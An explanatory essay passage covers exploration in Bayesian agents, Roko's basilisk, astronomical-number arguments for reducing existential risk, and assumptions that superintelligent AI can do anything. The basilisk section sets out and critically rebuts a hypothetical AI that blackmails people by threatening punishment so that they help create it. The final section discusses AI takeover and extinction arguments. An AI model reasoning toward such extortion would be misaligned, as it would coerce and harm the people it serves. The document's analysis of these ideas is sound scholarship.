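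Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration. Its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero over time in every computable environment, whichever universal machine supplied the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also suggests exploration as a way to reduce the problem, and mentions Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the real one. In the example above, about 1 draw in 101 would come from the original mixture, so after 100 draws the agent would have about a 63 per cent chance of having ignored the threat at least once.

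Exploration works well if the threat is false, but if it is true, the agent loses every later reward after a single deviation. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee about its average shortfall doesn't prevent this, because the shortfall at each step compares the agent with the best it could still do from where it is. Once ν gives only rewards of 0, no policy can do better, so the agent's shortfall is 0 even though it has lost all future reward.

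## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an imagined future AI

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk. Unlike the dogmatic prior, which assumes that an environment punishes disobedience, the argument for the basilisk tries to explain why a powerful AI would want to punish anyone. The argument fails at several points, and most of the people who first discussed it rejected it.

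### What happened on Less Wrong

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the idea on Less Wrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky had proposed building a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that would do what humanity would want on reflection. Roko suggested that this AI might punish people who knew about existential risks (those of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. Such an AI could save people who now die every day, so it would have a reason to frighten donors into helping to create it sooner. Roko also proposed that donors could escape punishment by buying a lottery ticket and committing themselves to giving away the winnings, since on one interpretation of quantum mechanics some version of them would win.

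Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within about four hours and banned the topic. He later said he had never believed the AI would carry out the threat. But Roko had mentioned someone who was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that some variant of it might work. He also thought spreading it would benefit no one. The ban lasted about five years and made the argument famous. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account of the affair, reports that Yudkowsky came to regard the deletion as "a huge mistake".

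*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Rob Bensinger, 2015) explains that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points, although many people took the ban as a sign that the site's users accepted the argument. Roko argued that nobody should build an AI of this kind because it would punish people. Later retellings reversed this conclusion, so that people should help build the AI to avoid being punished. Roko wasn't asking for donations, and Bensinger notes that those who describe the argument as a way to raise money never cite anyone who used it for that.

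The idea frightened some people. In a 2016 survey of about 1,600 people connected with Less Wrong, 8.8 per cent said they had felt anxious about the basilisk. A further 11.8 per cent said they had, but only because they worry about everything, and 79.4 per cent said they never had. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be typical, and people can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes the thought experiment as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". These groups may well discuss it often, but that doesn't show that they believe it.

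### The argument step by step

The popular version, which concludes that people should help, goes roughly as follows.

1. One day there will be a superintelligent AI that wants people to have created it as early as possible.
2. It will be able to identify and punish people who knew about it and didn't help.
3. It will gain by being the kind of agent that punishes them.
4. People today can foresee this well enough for the threat to influence them.
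5. The punishment would be far worse than the cost of helping, so people who know the argument should help to build the AI.

| Premise | Does it need near-unlimited power or knowledge? | Does it need a contested decision theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI will exist | No, though the AI must be far more capable than people | No |
| 2. It can identify and punish them | Yes, if they have already died | No |
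| 3. It gains by punishing | It needs detailed knowledge of how people respond | Yes |
| 4. People can foresee this | Yes, because people must predict a mind far beyond their own | Only to connect their prediction with the AI's choice |

If the AI arrives during a person's lifetime, premise 2 may require little more than good records. If the person has died, the AI would have to punish a simulation of them. RationalWiki objects that the information needed to rebuild a dead person no longer exists. The threat would also work only on people who care about a simulation's suffering as if it were their own. Other people would have no selfish reason to obey, so the AI would gain nothing by simulating them.

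RationalWiki lists about ten conditions that must all hold for the threat to be real, and points out that each added condition makes the whole chain less probable. If there were only five independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the chance of all five holding would be 1 in 100,000. But a low probability doesn't defeat the argument by itself, because someone can always describe a worse punishment, just as Pascal's mugger could always name a larger reward. Roko himself spoke of probabilities of around 1 in 500, which is too high to dismiss. A better reply must show that there is no good reason to expect the punishment.

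### Why would the AI carry out the threat?

By the time the AI exists, people will already have either helped or not. Punishing them would use resources and couldn't change the past, so an AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't do it. The AI would need an unusual decision theory to have a reason to punish anyone, although a person wouldn't need one to fear the punishment.

Roko found a possible reason for the AI to punish people in timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to functional decision theory. In his argument, people in the past have the role of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If they correctly foresaw that the AI would punish them, more of them might have helped.

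An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose the AI would gain 1,000 units from a person's help and would lose 10 units by punishing that person. Someone who responds to threats has a 5 per cent chance of helping if they expect punishment and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. Someone who ignores threats has a 1 per cent chance either way.

| The AI's policy | Value if the person responds to threats | Value if the person ignores threats |
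|---|---|---|
| Punish people who don't help | 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 10 = 40.5 | 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 |
| Never punish, and people expect this | 10 | 10 |
| Never punish, but people expect punishment | 50 | 10 |

If people ignore threats, the AI loses 9.9 units on average from its policy of punishing them and gains nothing. Refusing to respond therefore removes its reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky recommended this in his first reply to Roko, saying that people should accept mutually beneficial deals of this kind but ignore all blackmail.

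One person's refusal can matter even if everyone else gives in, because premise 2 says that the AI knows a great deal about each person. If it knows that a threat couldn't have moved someone, punishing that person is a waste. If it can't tell who would have refused, it has to consider the average. If nine people in ten ignore threats, punishing everyone who doesn't help is worth only about 4.1 units per person, compared with 10 for never punishing.

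The AI might instead commit to punishing people however they respond, so that refusing no longer protects them. But people could equally commit to refusing whatever the AI does, and nobody has proved which commitment should win. Yudkowsky thinks that rational agents ignore blackmail, but he admitted in 2010 that he had no formal proof. The missing proof weakens the reply, but it doesn't make the basilisk argument work, because a defender would need a theory on which the AI should make the threat and people should give in to it.

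The last row of the table raises another difficulty. Even with people who respond to threats, the AI does best if they expect punishment and it never uses resources to punish them. So it has a reason to carry out the threat only if people could have told whether it was bluffing. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth, including him, knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to arrange it. Two AIs that knew each other very well might be able to make such threats credible. One reader of the post agreed that the threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what might happen once AI has been developed.

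Defenders reply that a person doesn't have to predict everything about the AI. People can't predict a chess program's exact moves, but they know it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen. Perhaps they can likewise foresee the short reasoning that leads the AI to punish. However, anyone who can follow that reasoning can also see that bluffing would use fewer resources. An AI that cares about its resources has no reason to spend them on punishment if nobody could check whether it carried out the threat.

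The value of 1,000 units may also be far too high. The novelist Charles Stross pointed out that if AIs repeatedly improve themselves, people today will contribute only very indirectly to the eventual superintelligence. If a person's help is worth 100 units instead, the policy of punishing is worth −4.5 even when people respond to threats, compared with 1 for never punishing.

### Rival basilisks

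Even if somebody solved these problems and showed that a future AI could profit from such a threat, people would still have to know which threat to obey. One AI could punish those who didn't help to create it, while a rival could punish those who did, so avoiding one punishment would mean risking the other.

One can easily imagine other AIs that would give people reasons not to obey the basilisk. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a computer hates humanity for having made it, and a threat from an AI like that would be a reason to stop AI development. Another AI might punish people who give in to blackmail, to discourage blackmailers. RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI was possible. In 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection defeats it too.

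The reasoning also applies to the AI. It couldn't rule out that it was in a simulation run by a more powerful AI testing whether it would torture people. By the argument's own standards, it should leave them alone for fear of what the more powerful AI might do. The more powerful AI would face the same possibility, and so on without end.

Defenders answer that the simple basilisk is more likely than its opposite, and they give several reasons.

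- Almost any AI with goals can pursue them better if it exists, so it would favour its own creation.
- The basilisk is famous. If people and future AIs try to guess what the others are thinking, a famous idea gives them an obvious place to meet.
- Many people seriously expect a superintelligent AI to be built, which can't be said of a mugger from the Seventh Dimension.

The first reason applies to B as well as to A. If both want to exist, each wants people to help it. In any case, an AI can be glad that it exists without punishing people who didn't help create it.

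The basilisk's fame would matter only if it made people more likely to give in, and there is little sign that it has. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that its author knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about this kind of threat. Acausal trade means deals between agents who can't affect each other but can predict each other's choices. These people understand the idea better than most, so if the threat worked on anyone, it would probably work on some of them.

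The expectation that superintelligent AI is coming makes the basilisk more credible than Bostrom's mugger. But it is evidence only that some such AI will exist, not of what that AI would want people to do now.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing whether AI systems carry out costly threats when they have nothing left to gain. If the systems did, this would support premise 3, but it would make B's threat more credible as well as A's. To favour A, a person would need evidence about what a particular future AI would demand and which present actions would make that AI more likely than its rivals, and nobody has such evidence.

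Defenders can still say that A and B needn't be exactly equally likely, as Pascal's defenders say about rival gods. But obeying brings a certain loss, which in Roko's version includes all of a person's spare income. A slight difference in credence, with no evidence behind it, is a poor reason to obey.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* also describes the views of the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who doubts that a person would ever face a single threatening AI in isolation. If distant agents do influence one another by prediction, he expects that many such agents exist and share norms about how to behave. A norm against extortion would be a natural candidate, since extortion leaves almost everyone worse off. Defenders of the basilisk argument reply that such norms might not protect humans, just as human agreements often don't protect animals. Neither side has much evidence, but the possibility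 of such norms is another reason to doubt that the simple basilisk is the most likely case.

### An AI that punishes for its own sake

Some of these failures are particular to Roko's argument. His AI punishes people only to influence what they have already done, so the argument needs a reason why the AI would still punish them afterwards. It also needs people to predict the AI accurately, and the AI has no motive to punish them if they refuse to respond to the threat. These problems don't arise for a god who punishes people because they deserve it, or for the punisher in the dogmatic prior.

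A defender could avoid all three difficulties by imagining an AI that likes punishing people who didn't help it. This AI needs no special decision theory, and refusing to respond wouldn't deter it. But the supposed benefit to the AI was the only reason to expect it to demand help. An AI that just likes punishing people could just as well punish those who did help, or choose its victims by some unrelated trait.

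The remaining problem applies to any threat from an unspecified powerful agent. The agent's powers don't indicate what it would demand. Making the punishment worse raises the stakes of this threat, but also of every rival threat.

### People who worry about it

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that the moderators of Less Wrong hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. Explanations often don't help for long, because the person thinks of a special case the explanation didn't cover. The post suggests that by then the anxiety may be sustaining itself, and that working out the theory in more detail is unlikely to end it.

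It also gives a reason to stop thinking about these threats that doesn't depend on settling the theory. Worrying about them is a waste of time if they don't work on people, and if they did work in some unusual case, thinking about it in more detail would presumably do more harm than good.

The post recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and talking to someone in person about the worry. It also suggests seeing a therapist, or a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. The author calls these first guesses and says they haven't watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. RationalWiki, which got emails from distressed readers while the ban was in force, reports that others have worked through the fear and calmed down.

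## Astronomical numbers of future lives in the case for reducing existential risk

The best-known argument for spending money on reducing existential risk is that an enormous number of people could live after us if humanity survives, so even a tiny increase in the chance of survival is worth an enormous number of lives in expectation. The argument involves no threats, unlike Roko's story, in which an AI punishes people for not giving their spare income to this cause. Its quantities are all finite, as in Pascal's mugging, but the large numbers come from astronomy and estimates of computing power, not from a stranger's promise.

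### Bostrom's figures

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He puts the number of stars in it at about 10¹³. He then takes one estimate that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and another that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is

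$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}$$

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so this is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation would be a person, he also supposes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around each star. The loss is then more than 10¹³ lives a second.

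Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed in settling space, and he sums this up in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Because galaxies last for billions of years, even a small reduction in risk matters a great deal. Raising the chance of a billion good years by one percentage point adds 10 million good years in expectation, far more than anyone could gain by settling space sooner.

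In 2013 he gave a version without space travel or simulated minds, which Thorstad (2023) examines in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

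The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses a much larger number from Bostrom, 10⁵² happy people, and gives it only a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. An act that reduces the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ is then worth

$$10^{52}\times10^{-4}\times10^{-20}=10^{28}$$

lives. The multiplication is correct in all these cases. A change of 10⁻²⁰ is roughly the chance of getting 66 heads in a row with a fair coin, yet the product is more than a billion billion times the number of people now alive. But neither the 0.01 per cent nor the 10⁻²⁰ comes from a measurement. They are there to show how small the chances can be without changing the conclusion.

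### The same numbers for the opposite act

With 10⁴⁸ expected lives at stake, an act that changes humanity's chance of survival by one part in 10⁴⁰ gains or loses a hundred million lives in expectation. Suppose a new clinic will save 1,000 patients. It could also raise the chance of survival by that amount, because a patient's grandchild might discover how to stop an epidemic, or lower it by the same amount, because the grandchild might start one. Whether the clinic does good or harm in expectation then depends on its effect on humanity's survival, and the 1,000 patients barely change the total.

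Thorstad gives a similar example in which a driver might run over either the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent. We rarely know which way such effects go, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

Let a be the chance that an act saves humanity, b the chance that it dooms humanity, and N the number of lives at stake. The act's expected effect is (a − b)N lives. As with Pascal's rival gods, the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and a small difference can settle the decision. Because N is finite, we can ignore differences below 1/N, which are worth less than one life. But if N is 10⁴⁸, we would have to estimate the chances to 48 decimal places to know whether the difference is that small.

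A defender can reply that the direction of the effect is sometimes clear. A telescope that looks for asteroids makes it easier to prevent an impact, and nobody has an equally plausible account of how it would cause one. This is a fair reply when the effect is large enough, as with early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate cost about 14 cents per life saved, in expectation. But the reply gets weaker as the claimed effect shrinks. A technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, and someone who claims a benefit of 10⁻²⁰ needs to know that every such side effect is smaller than that.

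Bostrom's own paper shows how easily the conclusion can change with the assumptions. He first argues that if colonising the supercluster one second sooner adds 10²⁹ lives, we should develop technology as fast as possible. He reverses that conclusion once he includes the risk of never colonising it at all. He then considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, speed matters again if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, because those people could die of old age if precautions delay it.

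The numbers also don't show that preventing extinction should take priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects rival it in expected value, even for someone who thinks the far future matters most. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden on wars and famines that kill many people but not everyone. On standard population models, such disasters might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Someone who started with Bostrom's figures could therefore reasonably spend their money on preventing famine.

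### Risks that come back every century

The total of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is

$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000}$$

For the chance of lasting ten million centuries to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk per century, r, must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century alone, about 100,000 times higher. So lowering the risk over the whole period by a millionth of a percentage point may require an enormous cut in the risk per century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the chance of lasting ten million centuries is less than one in 10⁹⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰, and eliminating this century's risk multiplies that chance by only 1.25.

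Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates what a cut in this century's risk is worth. Its Simple Model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\cdots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 per cent, this is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone.

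1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives the century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r.
3. The reduction is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv.

So halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Halving a higher risk adds more to the chance of survival, but the future after survival is worth less, and the two effects cancel. Reducing this century's risk can never be worth more than v.

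If we instead reduce the risk by a fixed amount, the reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world. The table again uses Bostrom's population of a billion people, or a billion lives per century, and his risk reduction of 10⁻⁸.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century, including this century's | Value of reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
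| 20% | 5 billion | 50 lives |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 1 in a million | 10¹⁵ | 10 million lives |
| None for ten million centuries | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives appears only in the last row. People who say we live in great danger and expect the danger to continue should use the first row.

Later centuries may be better than this one. Suppose the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, and we reduce it by a tenth in this century only. If the nth century from now is worth n times as much as the present one, the reduction is worth half of a present century. If it is worth n² times as much, the reduction is worth 4.5 present centuries. These figures are modest, but if the risk is 0.02 per cent per century, they rise to 500 and about 5 million. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and value does not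 grow, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a present century.

If growth were faster, so that each century were worth 25 per cent more than the last, it would exactly offset a 20 per cent risk per century. Every century would then add the same expected value, and the total would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. A civilisation couldn't sustain that growth just by spreading through space, because even at a constant speed the volume it occupies grows only with the cube of time. It would also have to find ever better uses for the same resources.

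Thorstad shows how repeated risks affect a practical estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its original level. Their highest estimate of that risk is 2 per cent per century. They assume that without a catastrophe, the population would stay at 10 billion for a million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life.

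| Assumption | Years of life gained | Cost of each year |
|---|---|---|
| No other risks | 2 trillion | $0.125 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and the programme works in every century | 5 billion | $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and the programme works only in this one | 1 billion | $250 |

The best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100, so the programme is hundreds of times better than those charities under one set of assumptions and less than half as good under another. This is the version of the comparison most favourable to the programme. With a different estimate of the biological risk, about 0.014 per cent per century, the cost of adding a year of life rises from $18 to about $35,000.

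### How many people would there be?

Bostrom's figures are estimates of how many people the Earth or the stars could support, not how many there will be. In most rich countries, women have had fewer than two children on average for decades, although those countries could support many more people. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad uses, project that even without a catastrophe, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10¹⁶.

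A projection like this extends current trends for centuries, and the trends could change, so Thorstad also tests an optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. A million dollars can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly improve humanity's chance of surviving until the expansion begins. Improving the chance of survival is the better use of the money if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34 per cent a century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers spend a thousand years building up each colony before moving on to a star five light years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145 per cent a century.

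This makes the condition almost ten times stricter, but someone who expects an interstellar civilisation to be very safe would still accept it. Trends in human fertility are also weak evidence about simulated minds, which make up nearly all of Bostrom's 10³⁸. Thorstad accepts that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to the maximum than humans would.

### A small credence in a safe future

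Under the Simple Model, reducing this century's risk has little value because later centuries are assumed to be just as dangerous. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, and that risk will become very low if we survive it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It greatly changes the calculation, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and one in a million in every century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Survivors then have a 0.8 chance of reaching the safe period, which lasts a million centuries on average. The reduction is worth about

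$$0.02\times0.8\times1{,}000{,}000=16{,}000$$

centuries of human life, instead of the tenth of a century in the Simple Model.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that the hypothesis is probably false. Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that being probably false isn't enough reason to dismiss it. An expected value is an average over all the models a person takes seriously, so a 1 per cent credence in one model with enormous stakes can outweigh the other 99 per cent. In the example, someone with a 1 per cent credence in the safe future should value the reduction at about 160 centuries. Chappell makes one exception, when an equally credible model has equally large stakes on the other side.

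Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar reply with more figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity can ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10 per cent chance that, having escaped one catastrophe, it becomes that safe before another. Together, these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100. A 1 per cent chance that our descendants try to create as many people as possible reduces it by another factor of 100. Even if we start from 10³⁰ people instead of 10⁵², and give that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, 10²⁴ expected lives remain.

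It may seem that anyone who believes in a vast future must be absurdly confident about distant centuries. A reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that a person with a 10 per cent credence in the time of perils must think extinction almost impossible in the 50th century, if humanity gets there. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall quite slowly. If it is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, it is still about 2 per cent in the 50th. The chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of centuries is

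$$\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15+\cdots$$

which has no finite total. But this sum grows so slowly that the first ten million centuries contribute only about 16. If the centuries are equally valuable and Earth becomes uninhabitable after a billion years, the future is not astronomically large after all.

The reader's second thoughts have better support if the risk falls somewhat faster. If the risks in successive centuries are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below a half, by the same arithmetic as Robertson's growing dice. The risk in the 50th century is then about 0.04 per cent, which isn't absurdly confident. By the millionth century it is one in a trillion, and one could reasonably ask what would make humanity so safe.

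Thorstad answered in December 2025 that his critics were assigning a nontrivial probability to this future without arguing for it. Their hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then to stay low for a million years or more without exception. He sees no reason to start by giving this combination a probability of 1 per cent, or even one in 10¹⁵. He also notes that anyone can name other futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator called Carol tortures everybody for a very long time. Most of these futures must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another.

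Chappell is right that showing a safe future is unlikely doesn't show that it is too unlikely to matter, but someone still has to justify the probability, as Thorstad says. In the invented example, a credence of 1 per cent in a safe future makes the reduction worth 160 centuries, but at a credence of one in 100,000 the safe future contributes only 0.16 of a century, not much more than the Simple Model gives.

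Unlike Carol's dictatorship, the safe future has some evidence in its favour. People want to survive and will probably keep trying to. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post added that a civilisation spread over several star systems would be very hard to destroy completely. This evidence supports a much higher credence than we should give to Carol, but it doesn't show whether the figure should be 1 per cent or a thousandth of that.

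Thorstad also warns that each use of this reply lowers the expected value. If people answer an objection by giving themselves a 1 per cent chance of being right, they divide the expected value by 100. After a dozen such answers, 10³⁰ lives become a million, and an act that reduces the risk by one in a billion is worth a thousandth of a life. If the starting figure is 10⁵² lives, the same act is still worth 10¹⁹ lives.

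Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even 10⁵² is far too low. New technology might let the number of happy minds double with each fixed increase in energy, which could produce 2 to the power of a quadrillion minds. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this would offset any discount to the smaller estimate. But this reply relies on the same step as Pascal's mugging, in which the number named grows much faster than the credence shrinks. It also makes every other improbable effect just as important, including the chance that an attempt to protect humanity destroys it.

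The post goes further and says that the expected value of preventing extinction is clearly infinite. A reader replied that every act would then have infinite expected value, because infinite value is possible whatever we do. Hájek raised the same difficulty for Pascal's wager.

### Are these expectations defined at all?

Thorstad and his critics all assume that the future has an expected value. Vaden Masrani denies this in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, where he criticizes an argument by Greaves and MacAskill about a donor called Shivani. They argue that if the future contains a quadrillion lives, her $10,000 could save 100 of them in expectation by reducing the risk of a repressive world government. The same money would save about three lives if spent on malaria prevention, at $3,500 a life. Masrani objects that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely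 many possible futures. For example, somebody might shout any whole number, and each number would make a different future.

Elliott Thornley replied that this argument proves too much. There are also infinitely many ways to roll a die, because somebody might shout any whole number while it is in the air, yet the chance of rolling a 1 is still 1/6. Max Daniel made the same point using the example of guessing how many guests will come to a Christmas party.

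The replies are right about the mathematics. We can divide the 1/6 chance of rolling a 1 into infinitely many parts, such as 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 and so on, and the parts still add up to 1/6. Infinitely many possibilities cause trouble only if their values can grow without limit. If the future can't contain more than 10⁵² lives, its expected number of lives is between zero and 10⁵², however many ways it could turn out.

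Masrani then turns to the Pasadena game, which can leave the choice between pizza and Chinese food without a defined expected value. This is a real problem for people with unbounded utility, but it affects decisions about malaria nets as much as plans for the far future. Another reader objected that his argument also proves too little. If we knew that the universe and its future were finite, every expected value would be defined, but Masrani would presumably still distrust Shivani's figures.

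His answer is to treat probabilities as tools that we use when they help. Assigning 1/6 to each side of a die is useful, and we can check it by rolling the die. Nobody can test a probability about the next billion years like this, so he thinks it is wrong to compare Shivani's 100 lives with the three from malaria prevention. This objection no longer depends on infinity and is close to Thorstad's complaint about probabilities without evidence. It allows for exceptions where there is some evidence, such as records of past asteroid impacts.

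### When the risk is not tiny

Many people who want to reduce existential risk don't rely on tiny probabilities. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney describe the standard argument as starting from the claim that risks from nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology are at "worryingly high levels". If that is true, the lives of people alive today may be enough to justify trying to reduce those risks.

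There are about 8 billion people alive today. The table compares the two arguments, using the 10⁴⁸ expected future lives from earlier.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Present lives saved in expectation | Future lives gained in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 10⁴⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10⁴² |
| 10⁻²⁰ | less than a billionth of one life | 10²⁸ |

Someone who counts only present lives can ignore changes in risk of 10⁻²⁰ in either direction. An overlooked side effect of that size can't reverse the verdict on a project that reduces the risk by a percentage point. A large side effect could, if the project made a catastrophe more likely, but evidence of a large effect is easier to find. Thorstad's argument about later centuries doesn't affect these figures, because preventing a catastrophe now saves the people it would have killed, even if another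 catastrophe comes later.

In 2003, Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He therefore thought that people who leave out future generations should regard existential risk as very important but not completely dominant, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. They would have to compare costs and results, as they would for any other cause.

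The comparison depends on how high the risk is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. Ord's figure is one person's judgement, and people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a figure of 50 per cent, but for the collapse of civilisation, which many people might survive.

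Two larger studies covered AI in particular. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent under some wordings of the question and 10 per cent under another. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed.

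These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and success in forecasting elections a year ahead may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Both studies also predate the AI systems of the past two years. But even the superforecasters' figure would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive, and a 5 per cent risk would mean 400 million.

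A high risk is a reason to spend money only if the money reduces it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. At that lower bound, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Thorstad cites an estimate of about $5,000 for saving a life with bednets, which would make bednets the better buy for someone who counts only people now alive. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the AI spending would cost $1,250 per life and be the better buy.

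## Unlimited capability in arguments about superintelligent AI

How dangerous AI could become depends partly on what future systems will be able to do. Some arguments assume that a superintelligent system could do anything, which makes extinction easy to predict. These arguments don't rely on infinite value or an enormous future population, but they share a weakness with arguments about gods and predictors, because a system that can do anything could just as easily bring about the opposite result.

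### From "far better than humans" to "able to do anything"

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. A system could outperform humans this much without being able to do whatever it wants. Line 2 of the argument below adds the assumption that it can.

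1. A superintelligent system would be far better than humans at achieving its goals.
2. It could therefore achieve any goal and overcome any obstacle.
3. Some of the goals it might have would lead it to kill everyone.
4. If it had one of these goals, it would kill everyone, and no safeguard could stop it.

Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1, because an agent's position can limit what it can achieve, however capable it is. For example, a chess program that beats every human player still can't win with only a king left, since a lone king can't give checkmate.

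*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects predictions about superintelligence, some of which infer unlimited capability from greater intelligence. According to one, a system that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. Experiments on persuasion might support or undermine this claim, but faster and better thinking alone doesn't establish it.

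Line 2 also leaves the system's goals open, so we can replace the goal in line 3 with a different one.

| What the system wants | What follows if it can achieve any goal | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something that requires killing everyone | Everyone dies, whatever the safeguards | Never build it |
| Human welfare | It cures every disease and ends poverty | Build it as soon as possible |
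| To stop dangerous AI systems | No other system can do any harm | Build it before any other |

Hopeful arguments about AI can also assume unlimited capability. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat advanced AI as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, which would dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave only progress.

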